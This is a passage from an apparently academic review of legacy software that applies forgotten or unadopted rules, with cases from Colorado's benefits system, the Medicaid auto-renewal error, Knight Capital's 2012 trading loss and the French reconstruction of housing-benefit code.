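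Gurov's article mostly lists ways in which such studies, including his own, go wrong. An earlier version of his analysis suggested that more than half of all lines are never deleted. This was true of lines in their original wording, because many are rewritten first, but misleading about code tracked through its rewrites. Another early model seemed to predict the disappearance of lines extremely well until he noticed that its training data included lines added in the same changes as the lines it was tested on. He also found that 20 of 22 published studies of how long code lasts treat every way of disappearing as the same event, so a single median can cover code that disappeared because of a bug fix, a renamed variable or the end of a whole product.

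### How many people would have to leave

A line of code may remain in use long after the last person who understood it has left. Programmers measure this risk with the *truck factor*, the smallest number of people whose loss, whether they were hit by a truck or quit, would put a project in serious trouble.

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, estimated the truck factor for 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their method compares developers' shares in writing each file, then looks for the smallest group whose members are the main authors of at least half the files. Suppose the welfare office's program has ten files. Ana is the main author of four, Ben of two, and four other people of one each. If Ana leaves, six files still have their main author. If Ben leaves too, only four do, so the truck factor is two.

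The researchers then asked developers from 67 of the projects whether the results were right. In 84% of the usable answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors. Only 53% gave a positive or partly positive answer about the truck factor. Identifying who wrote the code is evidently easier than predicting what would happen without them. A colleague may have reviewed a file many times without ever editing it, and its main author may have forgotten it.

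Other studies have found that projects tend to depend on a few people. Ricca and colleagues found this in 20 open-source software (OSS) projects, according to *Myth: The loss of core developers is a critical issue for OSS communities* (2024). As that paper's title indicates, how much this dependence matters is in dispute.

Whether a project can recover depends partly on what counts as recovery. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examines cases in which every member of the critical group leaves, and defines survival as attracting new developers who take over the maintenance. Those developers might be able to make only small repairs, so survival in this sense does not by itself refute Bennett and Rajlich's claim that programs don't return from servicing to evolution.

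The truck factor may understate the risk of losing knowledge about an encoded rule, because it counts only programmers. The office could keep all its programmers and still lose the rationale for its income limit when an official retires.

### Unemployment claims in 2020

In March 2020 the pandemic put a sudden load on some of the oldest software in American government. Every US state had once run its unemployment insurance on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and 28 still did. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares them with the 22 states that had replaced it to estimate what the old systems cost the economy.

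He took daily data on credit and debit card spending and compared each state with its own level in January 2020, adjusted for the season. He then tested whether spending fell further in the COBOL states than in the others after the federal government declared an emergency on 13 March. This design, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of shocks that hit the whole country equally. It does not remove differences between the two groups that arose at the same time as the emergency for some other reason.

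Spending fell by 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. But these states also leaned more Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more. To allow for this, Navarrete adjusted for each state's Republican vote share in 2016, which shrank the gap to 2.8 points. Further adjustments for infections, poverty, education, benefit levels and unemployment reduced it only to 2.4. The margin of error around 2.8 runs from roughly 0.3 to 5.3 points, so there is much better evidence that an effect exists than of how large it is.

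Old software probably lowered spending by delaying payments to claimants. The share of claimants who waited more than 70 days for their first payment rose by 2.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states than elsewhere. But from June to December 2020, an average of 18.7% of new recipients across the states had waited that long, so old software added fairly little to a widespread problem.

It would be surprising if slower payment in some states reduced spending by about as much as an extra $600 a week for unemployed people increased it. Navarrete cites research by Ganong and colleagues estimating that this supplement raised total spending by 2.7%. He replies that the official figures on delay miss much of the difficulty. They start only once someone has successfully filed a claim, so they leave out the hours people spent on crashed websites and jammed telephone lines, and everyone who gave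 up. In May 2020 the number of people receiving a first payment was 14 times its 2019 average in the COBOL states, compared with 21 times in the other states, and the COBOL states never caught up. Delayed payments also affect shops and their employees. These effects may explain why the estimated fall in spending is so large, but Navarrete calls his evidence on people who gave up suggestive, and he could not separate one effect from another.

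He checked other explanations and found that the two groups of states received similar amounts per person from other large pandemic programmes. A different method, which builds a comparison for each COBOL state from similar states without COBOL, gave higher estimates of between 3.7 and 4.8 points. He also repeatedly assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random. The result for the real COBOL states stood out from the random ones, but only by a lenient standard that accepts a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm.

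COBOL can perform the same tasks as newer languages, as Navarrete acknowledges, and the states that kept it often had other old equipment, awkward websites and no mobile site. He therefore does not attribute the whole difference to the language. A state might have avoided some of the delay by making it easier to reset a password.

### A cost that appears when something has to change

Before the pandemic, the COBOL states were slightly less likely than the others to keep people waiting more than 70 days. Their programs handled ordinary claims well. They ran into trouble when claims multiplied and Congress changed the rules at the same time, extending benefits to self-employed people and adding new payments. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code that programmers had been extending for fifty years. It rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000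 in earlier years, and the state had to increase the staff handling them from 16 to 140. Several states looked for COBOL programmers, some of whom came out of retirement. This fits Naur's account of dead programs, which seem to work well until someone asks for a change.

Old software also influenced what Congress decided. According to a congressional adviser whom Navarrete consulted, policymakers wanted to replace a larger share of each person's lost wages. They knew that many state systems could not calculate this without long delays, so they added $600 a week to every payment instead. As a result, the typical recipient got more from unemployment insurance than from their previous job. As with the welfare office's three-digit income field, the policy was chosen to fit a technical limit, but here on a national scale. Someone who reads only the law could easily conclude that Congress meant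 to pay people more than they had earned.

Navarrete's cost estimates have fallen over successive versions of his research. A 2021 draft, whose abstract appears in Slashdot's *COBOLing Together Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (2021), put the fall in spending at 4.4 points and the loss to the economy at $181 billion in 2012 dollars. Navarrete (2024) reduced these to 2.8 points and at least $105 billion in 2019 dollars. Navarrete (2025) and the 2026 version both kept the 2.8 points, but the 2026 version gives a loss of at least $40 billion. This last drop came mostly from counting fewer days, because the new figure covers only the four months of the $600 supplement. At the same daily loss, the total from 13 March to the end of the year would be about $97 billion.

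Even $40 billion is far more than new software would probably have cost. Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 to modernize its system for up to $16.5 million. At that price, all 28 states would have paid $462 million in total. This comparison overstates the case for modernization, because large software projects often exceed their budgets and Navarrete notes that new systems do not always work better. It also relies on hindsight, since nobody knew in 2019 that a pandemic was coming. A state official deciding then whether to replace the system would have faced a definite expense and a risk of failure, while the existing program paid claims on time.

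### The oldest federal systems

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an inventory of old federal systems in July 2025. According to Citizens Against Government Waste's *GAO Reconfirms Federal IT Must Be Modernized*, the auditors asked agencies to name their three old systems that most needed modernizing and received 69 in total. They scored each on 16 characteristics, including age, running costs and security risks, and selected the 11 with the highest scores.

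Those 11 systems ranged in age from 23 years, at the Department of the Interior, to 60, at the Department of Defense, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had hardware or software that no supplier still supported, and seven had known security weaknesses. The auditors did not name the systems, to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. Because age itself added to the score, the 11 are weak evidence of how old federal software is in general, but they show that the government relies on decades-old programs for work as basic as processing taxes.

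A 60-year-old system may contain few 60-year-old rules. If its code followed the curve for the median open-source project, about one original line in forty would remain after 60 years, compared with one in 33 million if lines disappeared at a constant rate. The first figure suggests that a program with millions of lines could keep tens of thousands from its earliest years, though neither figure is a serious estimate for a military system. The inventory counts systems, so it doesn't show how many early lines remain, what they do or whether anyone still wants them.

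Replacing such systems is slow. In 2019 GAO identified the ten most in need of replacement. They were about 8 to 51 years old and cost about $337 million a year to run, according to agency figures in GAO's *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems* (2023). By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three, which FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025) identifies as belonging to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. Agencies expected to finish replacing four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had set no date for the last.

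In the GAO podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), the auditor Kevin Walsh attributes the delays to the systems' size and importance and to shortages of money and expertise. Many of the staff who knew how to maintain the systems have retired or left the government. Walsh also stresses that an agency needs a plan for switching off the old system, or it may end up maintaining two. Only three of the 11 systems had complete modernization plans, and two had none.

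GAO recommended in 2016 that the White House budget office make agencies identify their old systems and plan for them, but the office never finished its guidance. In April 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced H.R. 8408, a bill that would require agencies to do both. According to the technology company CGI, each agency's chief information officer would have to list every legacy system in use, and the agency's head would have to write a five-year plan to update, replace or retire them.

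## Case reports: systems that applied rules nobody remembered choosing

Case reports usually begin when an auditor, a lawyer or a regulator learns that people have lost benefits, or that a company has lost money, and traces the loss to the software. Well-documented examples include Colorado's benefit system, the renewal of Medicaid coverage across the United States, and a morning of uncontrolled share trading. In each, a program applied a rule that the organization had never adopted or had stopped using years before.

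### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

In September 2004, Colorado began using a program called the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) to decide who qualified for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A contractor, EDS, built the *rules engine*, which works through the logic of each case. The rules themselves were in *decision tables*, which state employees wrote and maintained. Citron found that by April 2007 programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. For example, CBMS:

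- refused Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorized;
- refused Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility";
- refused Medicaid to a child's relatives because the child already had it;
- stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, against Colorado law;
- gave food stamps to college students whose jobs took up fewer hours than federal law demands.

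Citron bases the total on the release notes in which the state recorded changes to its tables, so the figure includes only the wrong rules that somebody had found and corrected by the spring of 2007.

About 2.9% of Colorado's food stamp decisions were wrong before the launch, and 7.4% were wrong in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. EDS had not tested the system for mistakes in policy, and the state had tried it in a few counties for only twenty days before using it everywhere. Caseworkers reviewed the system's results and issued the final decisions, but hundreds of thousands of those decisions were still wrong.

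The state was slow to correct even rules that it could have known about. In May 2005 the *Denver Post* reported on a cancer survivor's trouble with the system, but the state corrected the cancer rule only in March 2007, according to the release notes. Meanwhile caseworkers entered false information to make the program produce the right answer, and officials published 5,943 pages of such workarounds. At two minutes a page, a new caseworker would have needed about five working weeks to read them.

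Such workarounds can make a later correction harder. Suppose a caseworker enters an income of zero for a cancer patient to get her past the unlawful limit. When a programmer removes the limit, the false zero stays in her file, where another part of the program may use it to calculate her food stamps. Someone then has to find every file with a false entry, and the false entries look like real ones.

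Many of the 900 rules most likely came from programmers' interpretations of policy. The consulting firm Deloitte, which reviewed CBMS in 2005, attributed the errors partly to programmers who had misread policy. Most Medicaid applicants face income limits, so someone may have applied the usual test to a group the law treats differently. The rule about an "approved facility" looks more like an accident, perhaps a condition meant for other applicants. These are guesses, because correction records show what was wrong with a rule but seldom why anyone wrote it.

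It is harder to say whether the cancer rule later became the state's policy. On Bant's account, an organization shows that it intends a result when it can see its system producing that result and lets it continue. A newspaper reported the cancer rule's effect in May 2005, so Colorado's officials could have known about it from then on. But they had hundreds of wrong rules to correct and were working through them, so the delay is better evidence of a backlog than of a decision to refuse cancer patients.

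### Policy without review

Citron uses Colorado to argue that programmers make policy that nobody reviews. An American agency that wants a new general rule normally has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. When it decides one person's case, it must give that person notice and a chance to be heard. CBMS both set general rules and decided individual cases. A programmer who changed a rule while translating it into code changed it for every applicant, which amounts to making new policy. Yet programmers have no delegated authority to make policy, the public could not comment on the new rule, and hardly anyone could see it.

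Citron uses an imagined case to show that a hearing is a poor remedy. A sixty-year-old woman on food stamps loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless for up to ninety days while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, and homelessness can increase their food stamps. A caseworker enters the facts, and CBMS classifies the woman as not homeless.

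The caseworker may have misdescribed the woman's stay with her sister, or the program may contain a rule that excludes anyone who stays with relatives. CBMS also asked whether a homeless applicant was a "beggar", though neither federal nor state policy called for the question, and the answer could have affected the result. CBMS kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so the woman could not find out which explanation was right. Correcting her file is enough if the caseworker made a mistake, but if the rule is wrong, the program will go on making the same decision about other people after she wins her hearing.

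American law does not require an agency to invite comments when it interprets an existing rule. An agency could rely on this exemption for some of a programmer's choices, such as how to round an income, but not for the limits for cancer patients, which contradicted the law they were supposed to carry out.

Blaming programmers also oversimplifies what happened. The people who wrote Colorado's tables worked for the departments in charge of the benefits, and Citron accepts that officials can distort a rule before any programmer sees it. Her argument is therefore stronger as a complaint about missing review than about who wrote the code. Technical staff can influence policy without writing any code. Citron reports that in Massachusetts they talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. An auditor who searched the program there would find no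 sign of this influence, because the rejected policies never reached it.

### Two decades of repairs, then a rebuild

The early errors led to a class action and to federal demands for money. Colorado repaid $9.4 million for food stamp errors in 2008, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The state later overhauled the system and described the project in *The Road to Transformation, Phases O & 1* (2019), a nomination to NASCIO, the association of state technology chiefs. In StateScoop's *Colorado is almost done migrating its huge benefits management system*, one official said the $20 million to $30 million spent was a fifth of what some other states had paid. The new version started on 27 August 2019. StateScoop's *Colorado’s new benefits management system has glitches* soon described a woman who could not enroll her daughter in Medicaid to get asthma medication.

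The overhaul did not make the system's letters reliable. Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025) reports that state auditors found problems in 67% of the letters sent to Medicaid members in late 2019 and 90% of those sent in early 2023. The Center is not neutral, since it is a campaigning group that brought the class action, but these figures are the auditors'. More than 85% of the people refused benefits for failing to provide information had never learned what information the state needed.

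Deloitte, which had reviewed the system in 2005, took over its maintenance in 2018. According to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy, the contract gives Deloitte full payment for work below the agreed standard if it can blame a "pre-existing condition in the CBMS system". The contractor therefore benefits when the origin of old code is unclear. The state had asked Deloitte in 2018 to identify the existing defects, but by 2024 the backlog had 57 projects. Deloitte estimated that they would take 175,500 to 250,000 hours, or 88 to 125 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

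In December 2024, Colorado hired its first head of product for CBMS, who commissioned independent technical assessments the following spring. The assessors found that the system's parts depended heavily on one another, though the state had believed it was modular, and that "spaghetti code" made even small changes risky and expensive. Her team then compared repairing the system with replacing it. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality reports that, surprisingly, a complete rebuild would be safer and would cost about as much as the extensive repairs. The early estimate was $140 million to $190 million over three to four years.

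That account relies on interviews and correspondence with senior Colorado officials, so it is largely the state's own explanation. The public figures do not settle the comparison. CDHS and HCPF's *CBMS Reprocurement Capital IT project* (2025), a presentation to legislators by the two departments responsible for CBMS, puts the cost of the rebuild at $139 million to $187 million. It estimates that handing the existing system to a new contractor would cost $47 million to $57 million, but describes the price of the necessary repairs only as "high costs".

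Their case for rebuilding depends more on risk. CDHS and HCPF warned legislators that major repairs to the aging system could have unexpected consequences because so many parts were connected, and could disrupt people's benefits. They also said it was difficult to track how CBMS reaches a decision. A state audit had criticized the lack of case histories nearly twenty years earlier.

However, CBMS was once the new system, and Colorado's food stamp error rate was two and a half times as high in the year after its launch as before. A rebuild removes the tangled code, but people have to translate the rules into code again, and they can misread the law just as their predecessors did.

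Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Information Technology Supplemental and Budget Amendment Request* (2026) explains that an earlier analysis had recommended keeping CBMS and seeking contractors for its separate modules. The situation changed with the assessments and with a 2025 federal law, H.R. 1, that altered the eligibility rules for Medicaid and food stamps. Adapting the old system to the law would have cost about $60 million, and the contractor's usual pace put the state at risk of missing federal deadlines. The old program became a pressing problem when the law changed, as the unemployment systems had in 2020.

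A legislative committee voted four to two to approve the rebuild on 15 January 2026, according to *Supplemental Budget Requests* (McLeer, 2026), an analysis for the legislature's budget committee. The first phase costs about $42 million, runs until June 2027 and is meant to give county workers one place to handle documents and tasks. McLeer gives June 2029 as the date for the full replacement, while the departments' estimate also allowed for June 2030. The Colorado Department of Human Services' *Technology* web page still lists CBMS as the system for casework and describes modernization as a multi-year effort.

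### One test for the whole family

Colorado's program had several different wrong rules, but in 2023 federal officials found a single mistake shared by many states' systems. States run Medicaid under federal rules and regularly check whether members still qualify. They must first look at information they already have, such as wage records. If it shows that a member is eligible, the state must renew her coverage without asking her for anything. Only the other members should get a form.

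During the pandemic the states had paused these reviews for three years. Soon after they restarted, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, discovered that many systems were testing households when the law required them to test individuals. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News* describes the mistake. If one member of a family appeared ineligible, the system sent the form to the entire household, and if nobody answered, everyone lost coverage. The difference can be as small as this:

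`if every member qualifies then renew everyone, otherwise send a form`

`for each member: if this member qualifies then renew, otherwise send a form`

The first version would work well enough if everyone in a family had the same income limit, but states set higher limits for children than for parents. Suppose the official poverty line for a mother and son is $20,000 a year. Their state covers parents up to 138% of that line, or $27,600, and children up to 200%, or $40,000.

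| Family income | Testing each person | Testing the household |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | Both keep their coverage | Both keep their coverage |
| 30,000 | The son keeps his coverage and the mother gets a form | Both need the form, and both lose coverage if nobody returns it |
| 45,000 | Both need the form | Both need the form |

At an income of 30,000, the mother may know that she earns too much and throw the form away, which would be sensible if the form concerned only her. But under the household test, her son then loses his insurance, even though the state already had the information to renew him.

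The two versions give different results only when the family's income is between the two limits. A tester who tried one poor family and one comfortable family would miss the error, much as the student teams missed theirs by testing one kind of debt at a time. The gap is wider in states that did not extend Medicaid to most low-income adults. If the limit for parents were 40% of the poverty line, or 8,000, the household test would put children at risk in every family with an income between 8,000 and 40,000.

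CMS wrote to all the states on 30 August 2023 and gave them two weeks to examine their systems. On 21 September, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. Twenty-nine states and Washington, D.C., had reported the problem, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*. Nevada and Pennsylvania each identified more than 100,000 people affected.

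CMS required the states to restore coverage, stop removing affected people for unreturned forms, and correct their systems. Daniel Tsai, the federal Medicaid director, said that some states could resume normal renewals by the end of the month and others would need months, according to a *Washington Post* report carried in KFF Health News' *Medicaid to be reinstated for nearly 500000 people mistakenly removed*.

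There is little evidence of how long the household test had been running. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families judged that it had been a key cause of wrongful loss of coverage "for a decade". That would date it to about January 2014, when the Affordable Care Act's new income rules took effect. This is plausible because states had to reprogram their systems for those rules. But the Center gave this estimate as its expert judgement on the day the news broke, without dated versions of any state's code, and the mistake may have entered the thirty systems in different years.

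The problem could plausibly have gone unnoticed for a long time because people move in and out of Medicaid all the time. A family that lost coverage for not returning a form looked like any other that had forgotten to send one back. When the states reviewed everyone after the pandemic, far more such families appeared at once. The pattern was also visible in statistics to anyone who knew to look. Children have higher income limits than adults, so automatic renewal should succeed more often for them, and the Center suggested treating equal rates as a warning sign.

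This was probably another case of interpretation. Thirty systems are unlikely to have had separate typing errors with the same effect, but treating the family as a unit is an easy mistake. Families often apply together, and federal rules let states give all members of a household the same renewal date. A programmer could easily go from renewing a family on one date to renewing it by one test. But some states may have copied the test from a shared design or contractor, and others may have used it as a workaround because their older files had room for only one renewal result per household. We can't tell which explanation applies to each of the thirty systems without the history of each program.

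In this case, state officials still knew that automatic renewal existed and what it was for, but at least some of them did not know how their program handled a family whose members had different limits.

### A trading function from 2003

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its trading software for about 45 minutes. The most detailed account is the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission closed its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

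Knight's order router, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the markets until each parent was filled. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter of the shares already traded to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2012, Knight wrote code for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange trading programme for small investors and reused the *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

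| When | What Knight did | Why nothing happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Stopped using Power Peg but left it on its servers | No order switched it on |
| 2005 | Moved the counter to an earlier point in the code, without retesting Power Peg | No order switched it on |
| Late July 2012 | Gave the flag its new meaning and installed the new code on seven of eight servers | The new trading programme had not begun |
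| 1 August 2012 | Received orders with the flag set to "yes" | The eighth server ran Power Peg without a working counter |

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. The counter would stop the router after ten purchases. Without it, the router cannot detect that the order is complete, so it keeps buying. Another part of Knight's system did register that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass that information to SMARS.

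The faulty code turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, roughly 19,000 for each order. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold. It lost more than $460 million getting out of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) described the firm as pushed to the edge of bankruptcy, and within a year it had merged with another company.

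Knight had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The wording might not have helped anyone who had joined the firm since 2003.

Knight's first attempted fix made things worse. Its technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the flag on incoming orders switched on Power Peg there as well. Reverting to the previous version is reasonable when new code appears to be failing, but here the previous version contained the dangerous function, and the orders now carried a flag with a new meaning.

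Knight originally adopted Power Peg as a deliberate policy, but nobody chose the rule it applied in August 2012, which was to keep trading however many shares the customer had already received. That rule was the accidental result of several deliberate acts. Knight chose to leave the old code in place, moved the counter because another application needed it, and reused the flag for reasons the SEC does not explain.

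Power Peg also shows how statistics on code survival can mislead. A count of surviving lines would have included it every year from 2003 to 2012, even though the firm had no use for it. The absence of complaints was uninformative too, because the code wasn't running.

Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market. Because that rule concerns safeguards, the order covers missing checks in much more detail than it covers what the programmers knew. According to the SEC, a simple second check of the servers or a retest in 2005 could have prevented the disaster. Knight did have controls on orders before they reached the router, and the SEC took account of its cooperation and later improvements. The firm had assessed its controls in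 2011 and concluded that they met the rule, but its staff had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

### How the rules came to light

| | Cancer limits in Colorado | Household test in Medicaid | Power Peg at Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest origin | Interpretation | Interpretation, perhaps a workaround in some states | Accident, from a function once adopted |
| Who bore the first loss | Patients | Families, mostly children | The firm |
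| What exposed the rule | Complaints and press reports, alongside a lawsuit and audits of the system | A federal investigation | A sudden trading loss |
| How long it was in effect | Up to two and a half years | Perhaps a decade | About 45 minutes |

Knight noticed its error fastest, and the money it lost was its own. Where errors were found more slowly, the losses fell on people outside the organization. This fits the earlier argument that an office has little financial reason to correct a rule that saves it money, but there are too few cases to show that this explains the difference in speed. Knight's program made more than a thousand trades a second, while a state reviews a family's coverage at long intervals, so Knight's error would have become visible sooner no matter who lost the money.

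In benefit programmes, outsiders look for both overpayments and underpayments. Federal agencies demanded repayment when Colorado gave people too much, and lawyers sued when it gave them too little. Overpayments are easier to find, though, because the federal government can audit a sample of payments, whereas someone the software wrongly refuses must first suspect a mistake. The letters CBMS sent often gave people no reason to suspect one.

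Citron remarks that the invalid rules might have stayed hidden if Colorado's failure had been less catastrophic. Case reports can therefore exaggerate how often forgotten rules cause serious harm. Suppose organizations have 1,000 forgotten rules, of which 900 are harmless, 90 do slight harm and 10 do serious harm. If investigators report none of the harmless rules, 10% of the slightly harmful ones and 80% of the seriously harmful ones, they will produce nine reports of slight harm and eight of serious harm. Almost half of the reports would describe serious harm, although only 1% of the rules cause it.

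Case reports can show that a program may apply a rule nobody adopted, and how it came to do so. They do not show how often this happens. They also do not show how often a forgotten rule is useful, because nobody investigates an old safeguard that is preventing fraud.

CMS asked every state the same question, so the Medicaid case provides a rate, though an imperfect one. Thirty of the 51 systems, or 59%, had the household test. The states examined themselves, and Texas, which reported that it tested individuals correctly, renewed hardly anyone automatically. CMS also asked about a rule it already knew was harmful, so the rate does not apply to encoded rules in general.

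If the technician had copied the new code to the eighth server, Knight's orders of 1 August would have gone through correctly, and no regulator would have had a reason to write about Power Peg. Power Peg had by then sat unused on the firm's servers for nine years, seven of them with a broken counter.

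## Reconstruction studies: recovering rules and reasons from old code

Before August 2012, a programmer reading the Power Peg code on Knight's servers could have worked out that it sent orders until a counter reached the size of the customer's request, but not that Knight had stopped using it in 2003, or why.

People who reconstruct old software can try to recover what the program does with a given case, which law or policy that behaviour implements, and why somebody chose it. A tester can find out what the program does by running cases through it. Identifying the law or policy requires evidence from outside the program, such as the minutes of a board meeting. The reason for the choice may have been given only in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

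### Rebuilding French housing benefits from the law

France pays housing benefits to more than 5.5 million recipients, at a cost of about €18 billion a year. Its governments created three benefits between 1945 and 1977 and have reformed them many times since. The result is six methods of calculation, four formulas and many exceptions. The national family allowance fund, CNAF, does most of the calculations with a system called CRISTAL, which dates from about 1997, and a newer component from about 2018.

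In *Règles, calcul et politique*, Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani (2022) describe their attempt to compare this software with the law. According to the abstract of their article *Rules, Computation and Politics*, they lacked access to CRISTAL's source code. CNAF had in fact published the code, but it was in COBOL and depended on a software engineering tool, and the researchers found it unreadable. CNAF had not published the newer component, which was in a proprietary language.

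They decided to rewrite the calculation themselves from the law. They collected 106 pages of statutes and regulations and turned them into 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours working side by side, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The whole job took one and a half to two months of one person's time. This was unusual. Merigoux (2023) notes in *Experience report* that most earlier projects had coded parts of the law that no agency had yet automated, so there was no official program to compare them with.

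*Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022) reports that CNAF's COBOL runs to about 6.9 million lines. That is roughly a thousand times the size of the rebuilt calculation, but the two are not directly comparable because CNAF's code covers many other benefits. The figure does give an idea of how much code a reader would have to search to find the housing rules.

Working from the law has an advantage over reading old code. Whenever the text allows two calculations, the person rebuilding the program has to choose one, and so discovers that CNAF's programmers must have chosen too, though not which calculation they chose. The researchers found some of the answers in the application forms, since a program can use only the facts that somebody collects.

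### Imprecision, simplification and invisibilization

Merigoux and colleagues sort the unnoticed choices they found into three types, which they call imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. Their slides list three examples but don't label them by type, so matching each example to a type takes some inference.

Simplification can confuse an applicant when a form reduces her family situation to fewer possibilities than the law recognizes. Suppose a form offers only "single" and "couple". A woman who has separated from her husband without divorcing him has to decide which box describes her. The programmer has left her to answer a legal question that looks like a simple factual one, and her answer may change the amount she receives.

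Imprecision probably describes a question about pregnancy. The form asks for the date of conception, and the researchers suspect that the programmers wanted it because it made the calculation easier. A program can subtract one date from another to work out how far along a pregnancy is. But many people know the date only approximately, so the calculation often starts from an estimate. The date is also medical information, and a programmer looking for a convenient input may not have realized that the question was intrusive.

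A borderline case between two of the housing benefits, APL and AL, seems to be an example of invisibilization, or making something invisible. The outcome favours the applicant, and the researchers think it may have escaped everyone's notice. Suppose a tenant's home could fall under either benefit, one of which would pay her 210 a month and the other 190. If the program always picks the first, she receives 210 and never learns that there was a second calculation. She has no reason to complain, and an official who looks at her file sees an ordinary payment.

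Case reports would probably miss a rule like this last one, but reconstruction doesn't depend on visible harm. Its weakness is that the researchers could not watch the official program at work or question the people who wrote it. They contacted CNAF's IT department but got few replies. They established that someone had made choices but had to guess at the reasons, so they call the reason for asking about conception "probable" and describe the generous case as only "possibly" unnoticed.

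### Regulations that follow the software

The researchers also held four interviews with ten officials from the housing, budget and social security departments that oversee CNAF. They learned that state engineers, not lawyers, write the regulations on how to calculate the benefits. The engineers work in specialized offices with little political attention, and the regulations they write resemble technical standards more than laws.

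When CNAF reports that its software cannot carry out a proposed rule, the officials rewrite the rule. This complicates the second level of recovery, because officials may have adopted a strange condition because the program could not handle the one they wanted. A reader who traces that condition from the program to a matching regulation might conclude that the program faithfully carries out official policy, and miss that the policy was written to fit the program. In the welfare office, it would be as if the board had voted for 999 because the files had room for only three digits, and the minutes recorded the policy without mentioning the files.

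The departments are badly placed to argue with CNAF because, according to Merigoux and colleagues, they have no access to its source code and lack the expertise to inspect or replicate it. The departments set CNAF's targets for improvement, but CNAF itself proposes them. This account comes from the overseers' side. CNAF's programmers might describe the arrangement differently, for instance by pointing out that somebody has to tell a ministry when a rule is impractical.

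The published law doesn't always say what officials meant, either. One ministerial order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another error left out a whole table of figures. The researchers reported both, and the government corrected them in July 2022. A programmer who copied the order exactly would have used an amount almost eight times the correct one. To notice the mistake, she needed to know roughly what amount was reasonable, which is the kind of knowledge Naur had in mind. Merigoux and colleagues treat such errors as a normal part of writing regulations, so anyone who rebuilds a program from the law can expect some of the differences she finds to be errors in the law.

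The team turned its program into a simulator for the people who draft the regulations, to give the departments more expertise of their own. The simulator shows each step of the calculation with a link to the relevant provision.

### What publication did for the income tax code

By contrast, people outside the French tax administration eventually learned to read its income tax program. *Pour une citoyenneté informatique* (Alauzen, 2024) traces the program from 1987, when the administration began to design it. In May 2014 a student helping to build a public model of French taxes asked for the code of the official online simulator. When the administration refused, he went to the commission on access to administrative documents and then to court. In March 2016 a Paris court confirmed that source code is a document the public may obtain, and a law passed that October added source code to the list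 of such documents.

The student's side had won, but none of them could use the code. The tax administration had written it in its own language, M, and translating it would have cost too much. The government's open data office supplied a converter from M to the common language Python for a two-day public event in April 2016, but participants still produced mostly small tools.

In 2019 Merigoux, then a doctoral student, began to examine the published code with methods for proving things about programs. He found that files were missing and that the converter simplified some of the calculation. He also found puzzles, including how the program rounded amounts. To resolve them, he had to question the administration repeatedly and write a new compiler with two colleagues, Monat and Protzenko. Their paper, *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, describes an old language that had become so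 limiting that programmers relied on workarounds to add the latest changes in tax law.

So it took five years from the first request until someone with the right training started on the problem. Understanding what the program did required more than publishing its code. Alauzen suggests that requesting code could be useful even if the requester can't read it, because an office that has to hand over its program may first check whether it still follows current law, or write some documentation. The tax case doesn't really test this possibility.

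### How Catala puts law and code together

Merigoux's team wrote the housing calculation in Catala, a programming language designed for laws that amount to calculations, such as tax and benefit rules. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, start from the fact that a statute usually states a general rule first and modifies it later, sometimes several paragraphs further on. In most programming languages, a programmer has to check the exceptions first or fold them into one long condition. As a result, the code for a single paragraph of law may be spread across several places.

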